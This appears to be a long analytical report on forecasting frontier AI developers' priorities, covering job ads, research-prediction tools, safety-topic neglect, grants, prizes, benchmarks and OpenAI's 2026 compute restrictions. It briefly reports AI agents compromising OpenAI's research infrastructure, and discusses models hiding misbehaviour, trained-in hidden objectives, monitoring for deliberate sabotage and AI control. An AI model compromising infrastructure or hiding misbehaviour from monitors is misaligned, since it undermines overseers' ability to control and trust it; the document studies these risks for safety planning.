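It also helps to check calibration, which means comparing the forecast probabilities with how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 40% of the events they put at 40% should happen. With ten such events, anywhere from two to six happening would be unremarkable, so judging calibration takes dozens of questions.

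### What happened to the signs of March 2026

Job postings from March 2026 are a decent test because Epoch AI published its count at the time and enough has happened since to score a forecast. Denain and Hutcheson found three sizeable groups of openings for new kinds of product: nine robotics roles at Google DeepMind, seven robotics roles at OpenAI and fifteen roles for OpenAI's consumer device.

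In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, on November 10, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This at least loosely matches the job ads, which had pointed to a humanoid with dexterous hands, although the release was a model and doesn't show that DeepMind has built such a robot.

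However, little of this was due to the ads. DeepMind had released robot models before, as the version number suggests, and a forecaster could reasonably have given a 90% chance to another one in 2026 without looking at the ads. Raising the odds fourfold would have taken the forecast to 97% and improved its Brier score by less than 0.01.

OpenAI's robotics roles involved large-scale training of robots in simulation, and some of the ads suggested production was scaling up. Rumage relays a Business Insider report that OpenAI had 100 people collecting data to teach a robotic arm household tasks such as folding laundry. These signs suggested OpenAI was working towards building a robot, but it then disbanded its separate robotics team in November. Shao reports that the researchers went to the main research team under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware staff went to the applied organisation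 under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The company said robotics remained a core part of its long-term vision, and Altman was aiming for a first public demonstration of a humanoid in 2027.

The device also fell behind schedule. In May 2025, the promotional video for OpenAI's purchase of Jony Ive's startup hinted at an unveiling in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in January that the company was "on track" to unveil it in the second half of the year. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that three weeks later, OpenAI told a court in a trademark case that the device wouldn't ship before the end of February 2027. The company had originally planned to ship it before the end of 2026 and hadn't yet made any packaging or marketing materials.

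Lehane and the court filing don't contradict each other, because unveiling a product and shipping it are different events. In July, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over trade secrets. *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. Fortune (2026) noted that month that the device had no release date. In October, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*).

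Suppose that in March a forecaster had used a crude rule that gave an 80% chance to any domain with at least five openings. The rule does badly on one kind of question and well on another.

| Openings in March 2026 | Product or model out by the end of 2026? | Still working on it in the autumn? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 9 in robotics | Yes, on November 10 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 7 in robotics | Not by early December, and the humanoid's first demonstration is planned for 2027 | Yes, spread across other teams |
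| OpenAI, 15 for a device | No, not before the end of February 2027 | Yes |
| Brier score of the 80% rule | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The rule scored 0.44 on releases, much worse than answering 50% every time, and 0.04 on whether the company was still pursuing the domain. Three cases at two companies can't establish much, but the pattern makes sense because hiring shows that a company is working on something, while products, especially physical ones, take longer than their makers expect. Job ads are probably good evidence for estimating q but poor evidence for forecasting anything with a deadline less than a year away.

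The court filing was a better guide than the job ads to when the device would go on sale. It was public in February, so anyone who had read it in March would have put the chance of a 2026 release close to zero. Misleading a judge is riskier for a company than being vague in an interview. OpenAI may have had a reason to make the launch look distant, since a trademark case is less urgent if the product is far from release. Even so, a date that a company commits to in court deserves a lot of weight.

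### A sign that misled

In April 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had broken up its science team, and the team's head, Kevin Weil, left. A forecaster would naturally have lowered their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would pursue scientific problems. That estimate looked badly wrong after OpenAI took on the Millennium problems in September and published its large set of new theorems in October.

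The reports about the team could be accurate and still give the wrong idea about the work. OpenAI's mathematical results came from its strongest general models, running on large amounts of compute, and didn't require a separate science team. The company still wanted the results. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*, from November 15, calls faster scientific discovery one of the most impactful ways to pursue the company's mission. Its *Science* page lists a particle physics result from the same day, which GPT-6 Astra helped turn into a detailed proof, and an offer of free access to its best models for 200,000 researchers.

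The break-up may be a sign that OpenAI gave up on some experimental work while it pushed harder on theory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reports that Weil's new company is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry. OpenAI's results since April have mostly been in mathematics and theory, where a model needs no laboratory. However, Weil could have founded his company for other reasons. Separate questions about mathematics and laboratory chemistry would have caught this difference, which a single question about "science" would miss.

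Other break-ups have meant different things. When OpenAI closed its original robotics team in 2020, it left robotics for about four years. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that robot data was scarce and that other routes to general AI looked more efficient. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026), Randolph reports that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task DeepMind built it for, and that scientists elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. OpenAI's November 2026 change moved its roboticists closer to its general models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI probably saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

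Only the 2020 closure clearly meant that a company was abandoning a domain, so a break-up should get a fairly small likelihood ratio, maybe 2, in favour of the company leaving the domain. Finding out where the staff went is more useful, because the company keeps the knowledge and preferences of people who move to its main research team but loses those of people who leave to found startups.

Reporters can also learn of a change before the company has finished making it. OpenAI had booked a booth at a leading robotics conference in Austin for the week of the November announcement. Fortune's reporter found the booth empty, though someone counting exhibitors would have recorded OpenAI as a committed robotics company.

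### Computers that predict research directions

Some researchers have tried to automate part of this job by predicting what scientists will study next. Krenn, Buffoni, Coutinho and colleagues (2023) did this for AI research in *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network*. They built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 papers, linking two concepts when they appeared in the same paper. Foster and colleagues used the same idea for the network of chemicals in their study of caution in biomedicine. The task was to predict, from the network as it stood in a past year, which unlinked pairs of concepts researchers would link in the following years.

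Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods. The best ones used hand-picked network features, such as how many links each concept already had and how many neighbours a pair shared, and they beat methods that learned everything from the raw network. Popular concepts that share many neighbours tend to get linked, which fits sociologists' earlier finding that scientists stay close to familiar topics.

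*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2025) predicted which new pairs of concepts would attract many citations, using a network built from over 21 million papers. The predictions had an AUC above 0.9 in most experiments. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen miss, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

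When hits are rare, a method with an AUC of 0.9 can be wrong about most of the pairs it flags, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that a prediction is right. Suppose that one unlinked pair in 1,000 will become a hit, and that a method with an AUC of about 0.9 catches 80% of the hits while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Out of a million pairs, it would flag 800 hits and 99,900 pairs that never become hits, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its predictions would come true. That is about eight times better than picking pairs at random, so the method could still help someone narrow a long list of candidates.

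Sourati and Evans (2023) predicted discoveries by modelling the scientists who might make them as well as the subject matter. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* describes models that take random walks through a network of scientists, materials and properties. A material and a property end up close together if the same people, or their co-authors, have worked on both. Including the scientists improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the content of papers, with the biggest gains where there was little literature.

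The finding suggests that where the experts are is a better guide to what frontier developers will pursue than which problems are interesting. A forecaster can apply this roughly by looking at whom a company has hired. For example, Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a mathematician on its staff.

Language models offer another approach, which helps more with s than with q. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues showed a system two research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas appeared after the underlying models' training data ended. A model trained on thousands of earlier pairs and given a tool for looking up papers was right 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On language-processing ideas, it scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. General models such as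 OpenAI's o3 also did no better than chance, even with the look-up tool. Those models are old, so the result may be a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. But as in the study by Bao and colleagues, the gain came from training on past cases.

None of these studies tried to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do. They depend on published papers, and frontier developers publish fewer and fewer. Their systems predict topics much narrower than robotics or coding, and learned from thousands of past cases, while someone forecasting companies' major pushes might have thirty. For now, automated tools are probably most useful for finding ideas close to what a team already does, and people still have to estimate whether its leaders will fund them.

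### Common mistakes

Developers sometimes drop projects they have announced, though forecasters often treat announcements as commitments. In April 2026, Rumage listed nine side projects that OpenAI had announced. By then, OpenAI had shut down Sora and "indefinitely" paused ChatGPT's adult mode. It had also dropped Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT, six months after launch because handling retailers' transactions was harder than expected. OpenAI had therefore abandoned or paused roughly a third of the list, mostly within a few months. The list came from an article about dropped projects, so the usual rate may be lower, but an announcement clearly doesn't justify a 95% probability that the developer will stick with a project.

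Another mistake is choosing the questions after seeing what happened. Someone who works back from DeepMind's November release to the job ads of March will conclude that job ads predict releases. A fair test starts with the March list and follows every entry, including DeepMind's two roles for smart glasses, OpenAI's two for social products and its single opening for a jobs platform that it had promised by mid-2026. The three cases in the backtest above have the same problem, because they are the ones that made the news. Forecasters can avoid it by listing all the domains in advance, giving each a probability, and scoring every one, including those where nothing happened.

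People also confuse the end of a product with the end of the research behind it. Sora, which OpenAI later planned to revive, is the clearest case. Instant Checkout is a smaller one, since ChatGPT continued to compare products and prices, and retailers could build their own checkout. A company closes a product when it loses money or customers, and neither is strong evidence of whether the underlying ability is still useful to its other work. Forecasters should write separate questions about the product and the research, and expect the answers to differ.

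## What safety researchers can prepare in advance

If safety researchers can forecast which capabilities developers are likely to pursue, they can start early on the tests and safeguards that take a long time to build, and skip research that companies will do anyway.

### What to test for and when to start

A frontier developer is very unlikely to try to build a model that can design biological weapons. If models gain that ability, it will probably come from work on medicine, laboratory science or general reasoning. Similarly, models get better at hacking as they get better at coding. Safety researchers can therefore anticipate most dangerous capabilities by forecasting developers' work in harmless domains that use the same skills.

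The formula q·s + (1 − q)·r helps testers decide where to spend their effort. When r is high, the ability will probably appear whatever developers choose to pursue, so testers should check every new model for it. When r is low, testers can wait until a developer starts pursuing the ability. Delicate laboratory work by robots probably has a low r, so testers could wait until a developer starts hiring for it.

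How long researchers can wait also depends on how early public signs appear. OpenAI announced its target date for an automated researcher 29 months ahead, but purchases of training environments probably give less than a year's notice. Researchers can wait for a sign before building a filter that takes three months, but usually not before building a safeguard that takes two years.

Suppose a safeguard against a dangerous capability takes 24 months and $2 million to build. If the capability comes, it will arrive in 30 months, and signs of it will appear 9 months earlier. A team that starts now will finish with six months to spare, while a team that waits for the signs will finish 15 months late. If each month without the safeguard does $1 million of harm, starting now avoids $15 million of harm if the capability comes and wastes $2 million if it doesn't. Starting now is therefore worthwhile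 if the chance of the capability is above about 12%. In this hypothetical case, a rough forecast is good enough, since estimates of 30% and 60% lead to the same decision.

Researchers have to make some preparations early because they can't make them later. For example, nobody will be able to measure in 2028 how much time OpenAI's staff spent checking AI-written code in 2026 unless somebody recorded it at the time.

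### Tracking the automation of AI research

Automated AI research is the strongest case for early preparation, because q is already close to 1. OpenAI has set dates for it, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years ..." (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). A developer would want such a system even if no customer did, because it would speed up the developer's own work.

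The forecast of how fast AI will progress affects every other forecast. If progress became twice as fast, a capability that was two years away would be one year away, but recruiting volunteers for an experiment or negotiating access to a company's data would take as long as before.

Chan and colleagues worry that AI could speed up capabilities research more than safety research. AI progresses fastest on things people can measure, and safety is harder to measure, partly because a model might hide its misbehaviour.

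Their other concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if AI agents produce more code than people can review, or if staff lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them constantly, which human employees wouldn't accept.

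Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The table shows seven of them.

| What to track | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI is improving at safety research as fast as at capabilities research | Most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Companies may have to train or test extra models |
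| Staff surveys | How much faster people think AI makes them | People judge this badly |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check AI's work | Needs tracking software and raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | How large the oversight gap is | Takes the most effort of the metrics for companies |
| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Whether oversight could work | Needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
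| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Could also rise because training runs get bigger |

A company could start collecting some of these figures, such as survey results and spending shares, within weeks. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the split of compute, and they can write the surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

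Metrics that are easy to collect tend to be the weakest. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

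### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR then got much deeper access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. AI may be improving more slowly at messy work, so the estimate is partly what Epoch AI calls "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

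The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making the recent rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals. Better records from 2024 would have made these explanations easier to check, which is a good reason to start measuring early.

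METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no compute or data bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but they have to trust METR about the role of AI.

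A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three.

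Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive to triple the rate of progress on methods. Cotra's range for the speedup in methods was two to three times, which means four to nine times for labour. She then raised her labour estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

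The answer depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour counted for two thirds of the total instead of half, tripling progress on methods would take only about five times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too.

Companies' public statements can also mislead readers about how far automation has gone. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a lot but hadn't yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought it plausible that it had already passed that level. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. Rounding can explain the difference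 between the two versions, but the public one gave readers a more reassuring impression.

This matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches requirements to the factor of two when AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. A safeguard meant to start at a threshold therefore has to be ready some months before anyone expects to reach it.

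It was easy to predict that Anthropic would try to automate its own research, but harder to predict how fast it would succeed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed.

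METR tried to learn whether Anthropic had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. For safety planning, it's at least as important to know whether Anthropic's safety research had sped up as much.

### Which safety topics companies work on

Researchers can also forecast which safety topics companies will pursue. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts each of 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 into one of 11 topics. The papers cover how to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse.

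They then asked how a company would benefit from work on each topic through its reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products, and used the answers to predict which topics companies would continue to neglect.

| Topic | Papers | Prediction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | No large fall |
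| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design (building AI in ways that are safer than today's neural networks) | 2 | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Stays neglected |
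| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Stays neglected |
| Control (staying safe even if a model is working against its developer) | 0 | Some growth |

Incentives explain much of the pattern. Companies have a commercial reason to want human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful. Model organisms have little commercial benefit and carry some risk, since they could alarm the public, encourage regulation, or make a company more liable if something went wrong by showing that it knew about the danger. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to study the problem.

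Paper counts can make a problem look more neglected than it is. A company may keep robustness research private because publishing it could help attackers. For papers found outside company websites, Delaney and colleagues counted only those with a first author at one of the companies and certain terms in the title, so they missed some of DeepMind's work on how AI agents cooperate.

Strauss and colleagues defined safety more broadly and reached a different view of what companies neglect. They compared 9,439 generative AI papers from companies and universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks that appear once a product is in use. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, they found 67 company papers (4% of company output) and 217 university papers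 (6% of university output).

Universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as companies overall, but the gap was much wider on misinformation (53 university papers to 8 company papers) and medical uses (53 to 9). On accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, the count was 28 to 24. Accuracy makes products better, so the smaller gap there fits the idea that companies study the risks that also drive away customers. No company paper covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

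A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and companies may study these risks without publishing. The data also end in early 2025. OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench in 2026, so companies may have started to fill some of the gaps.

### Whether outsiders should work on what companies neglect

According to the neglect argument, safety researchers outside the companies have limited money and staff, so they should choose important topics that companies will ignore. If they do research that companies will do anyway, they mostly duplicate the work.

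A simple way to write this is

value of outside work = V × (1 − c) × a

where V is the value of the result if companies use it, c is the chance that companies would produce it in time themselves, and a is the chance that they adopt it. This assumes that companies can predictably neglect a topic, that outsiders can do the research with the access they have, and that companies will use the results.

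Delaney and colleagues' predictions are an early test of whether anyone can foresee which problems companies will neglect. They expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed it was promising, and they seem to have been right. METR has since tested the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, and such monitoring is a central part of control.

Delaney and colleagues' prediction about model organisms has been less accurate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, led by Anthropic researchers, in which one team trained a hidden objective into a language model and other teams tried to find it. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic might continue this work against its incentives, but a funder who had forecast no such work from Anthropic would have been wrong.

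Multi-agent safety may also be less neglected than it looked in 2024. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem in 2026, so it has a strong reason to make its own agents work together properly. It has much less reason to study how its agents interact with a competitor's, so that is probably a better topic for outside researchers.

Interpretability is an example of how part of a popular topic can become neglected. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well enough to support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider these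 tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Delaney and colleagues were right that companies would keep working on interpretability, but a funder who relied on that might have assumed that Anthropic would also do the long-term work. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to prefer quick and likely results within research on human feedback, and the same reasoning would have predicted the change in interpretability. How soon research produces results may be a better guide than its topic to whether companies will neglect it.

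A problem that developers neglect isn't always worth taking up. Anthropic's team moved away from full explanations partly because they were hard to produce, and outsiders would face the same difficulty. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long championed a theoretical approach to safe AI, moved away from that approach because it doubted the work would produce results in time. Other outsiders may also have filled a gap already. By 2024, for example, a British government agency had put £59 million into safety by design.

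Adoption is the weakest part of the argument, because whatever makes a company neglect a topic can also make it ignore the results. Suppose companies have an 80% chance of doing one project themselves and an 80% chance of adopting an outsider's version. For another project of equal value, both chances are 10%. Multiplying the chance that companies won't do the project by the chance that they would adopt an outsider's version gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the popular project and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the neglected one. The neglected project is the better choice only if its chance of adoption is above about 18%.

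It therefore helps to ask why companies neglect a topic. If the research is unlikely to succeed but its results would be easy to use, outside researchers can take the risk, and companies will probably adopt what works, as they seem to have done with AI control. If using the results would make products worse, as some limits on power-seeking might, companies probably won't adopt them unless customers or regulators insist. Research on addictive chatbots can be useful even if no company adopts it, because courts and regulators can act on it.

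Safety evaluations are an exception to the neglect argument. Companies already do many of them, but they have a reason to write tests their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support outside evaluations however much the companies do. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is a good example of why outside evaluations are useful, since Anthropic had already measured the same acceleration but described it in milder terms than METR did.

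Limited access restricts what outsiders can do. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, reports of safety incidents, and their training data, and Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly check safety claims without these. METR had far better access than most, but Anthropic could still decide which evidence became public. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access to models and free use of them, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw both.

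Other research needs less access. Delaney and colleagues point out that academics can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, but a technique that works on a small model may fail on a frontier one. Anthropic had this problem with its own research, when the method its agents found for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to production scale. Before they start, outsiders who work on small models should therefore try to find someone at a company who will agree to repeat the experiment on a large one.

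## Ways to change what developers choose

Outsiders who want a company to repeat an experiment on a large model depend on its goodwill. Governments, funders and the companies themselves can change which problems people work on by paying for, honouring or measuring some kinds of work, or by restricting the alternatives. The best evidence on money and honours comes from academic science, and the best on restrictions comes from OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

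### Grants

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what it costs to move a scientist to a new topic, using targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the NIH wants more work on a particular disease or method, it issues a request for applications, and scientists decide whether to apply. The data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health. Myers measured how close each request was to a scientist's past work by comparing the request's wording with the abstracts of the scientist's papers.

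The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took an extra $1 million a year, which brought funding to four times the usual amount. This implies a usual grant of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is a small move, and ACSH's example of roughly this size is a researcher who switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same approach and the same laboratory animal.

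The exact premium is uncertain. ACSH also describes it as an award about 65% larger, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, and the published abstract reports only that small changes require "a substantial amount of funding". But the evidence that familiarity matters more than money is strong. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that a request in the top percentile of similarity to a scientist's earlier work had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as one at the 80th percentile.

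Scientists also disliked competition. They wanted about $80,000 more in award money for each additional competitor, which gives a rough dollar estimate of the effect of crowding described in the theoretical models.

Even when grants change what scientists study, the change may not last. Many scientists went back to their main interests when the grant ended. The grants raised publications by 16–24%, but ACSH reports no difference in quality between the work of winners and losers. Myers seems to have become more optimistic that targeted grants are worth the extra cost. In 2018 he found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar, but in the published version he suggests that the extra costs may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

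An extra $1 million a year would be about 0.005% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026, so grants of this size won't change what a frontier developer works on. They can change what academics who build tests and safeguards work on. Myers's results suggest that a funder who wants more work on AI control would probably get more for its money from computer security researchers than from people whose work is unrelated to catching intruders.

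Public money could still draw a company to a neglected problem by making the problem worth more, for example through a guaranteed purchase. In the earlier example with two developers, one of them switches once the value of the second problem rises from 6 to more than 7.5. A government would need a much larger budget to do this in a domain where companies already earn billions.

### Prizes

A prize could be a cheap way to attract scientists if many of them follow the winner into the winner's topic. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) tested this with 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers.

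For each prizewinning topic, they found five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize. "In the same way" covered six measures, including papers, citations and the number of scientists who entered the topic. They then compared the topics after the prize, using

Δₜ = ln(Yₜ) − ln(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is the size of the prizewinning topic t years after the prize and Ỹₜ is the average size of its matches. For papers, Δ was 0.335 after ten years, which means the prizewinning topics had e^0.335 − 1, or about 40%, more papers. They also gained 37% more new entrants. Nearly half of these were publishing for the first time, so prizes seem to attract people who haven't yet built up expertise somewhere else.

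Prizes are less dependable than the averages suggest. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, and we would expect about 50% if prizes made no difference.

The matched topics had the same growth before the prize, which addresses the simplest form of the concern that committees pick topics already on the rise. But committee members are experts who hear about promising results long before these show up in publication counts, so they may honour topics that are about to take off. Growth was strongest when the prize honoured recent work, which fits this explanation but would also fit if scientists see more left to do in a new topic. Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal.

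Grant funding doesn't explain the growth, at least in biomedicine. In a subsample of 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the funding was flat before and after the prize. But the prize committees may still have picked topics that were going to grow anyway.

A prize doesn't necessarily bring attention to others working on the winner's subject. Azoulay and Stuart, with Brian Reschke, studied scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious honour. After the appointment, citations to other people's papers on closely related subjects fell substantially on average. A prize could still draw more people into a topic while concentrating the credit on the winner.

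These prizes honour finished work, whereas the Millennium Prize Problems offer money for work that nobody has done yet. In OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, though, the list seems to have mattered more than the money. A prize for a safety problem might similarly give companies a famous target. However, most safety problems lack the decades of fame and the computer-checkable answers that the Millennium problems had.

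### Benchmarks

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but that language models did very badly on. Frontier developers hardly mentioned ARC for about five years. In June 2024, Chollet and a partner announced a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 75.7% on a private set of the puzzles, and rivals soon began to report scores on later versions.

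The prize money can't have been OpenAI's main motive, because the contest's rules excluded models like o3. Reasoning models had just made the puzzles solvable, and a rival's high score gave other companies a reason to publish their own. Like FrontierMath, the test probably influenced which abilities developers wanted to show more than which ones they decided to build.

Safety tests have had mixed success in changing what developers work on. MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses 134 text-based adventure games to measure how often an AI agent seeks power or harms others to reach its goals. Academics have used it, but frontier developers don't seem to report it regularly in their releases. Customers don't ask for good scores on it, and a bad score would embarrass the developer.

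Another test, MASK (Ren and colleagues, 2025), measures whether a model lies under pressure. In 2025 xAI made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK one of its conditions for releasing a model. That limit is quite lenient, so a company can adopt a test without changing much.

Outsiders can also influence what companies measure about themselves. OpenAI adopted Epoch AI's list of research tasks soon after it came out. The list was free, and OpenAI could use it to answer a question it already wanted to discuss in public.

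A test probably changes a company's choices most when a rule ties consequences to the result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The company restricted work on the model, and the compute that researchers used for Astra fell by more than half within a week.

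### Restrictions

On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training. It then restored the service with much tighter rules. RL compute fell sharply while teams reorganised their work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. Researchers had to isolate any workload that ran model-written code and keep the riskier ones off the internet. The rules required automated monitoring of all RL training that gave tools to models at or above the level of Sol, one of OpenAI's strong models. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August.

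The monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitored. Overhead like this gives researchers a reason to switch models if it applies to only one. If it applies to every strong model, they have little reason to switch, though they may run fewer experiments.

The second step, in August, applied the strictest rules to Astra and to cybersecurity work. The following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

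These three percentages give the relative sizes of the two groups. If Astra started with 100 units, it lost 59.2, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3. Since 50.3 was 17.2% of what the other models had before, they started with about 293 units.

| Compute in the analysed RL work (Astra before = 100) | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
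| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI called the pattern consistent with substitution, in which people or compute move to other work when one line of work is restricted. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the compute.

Compute can move quickly, but one week at one company isn't enough to tell how much of the movement the restriction caused. In August, OpenAI was still clearing workloads to resume after the July shutdown, so the use of other models might have risen anyway. The week before was also an unusual baseline, because most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Some of the fall may have come from finishing those tests rather than from stopping capabilities research.

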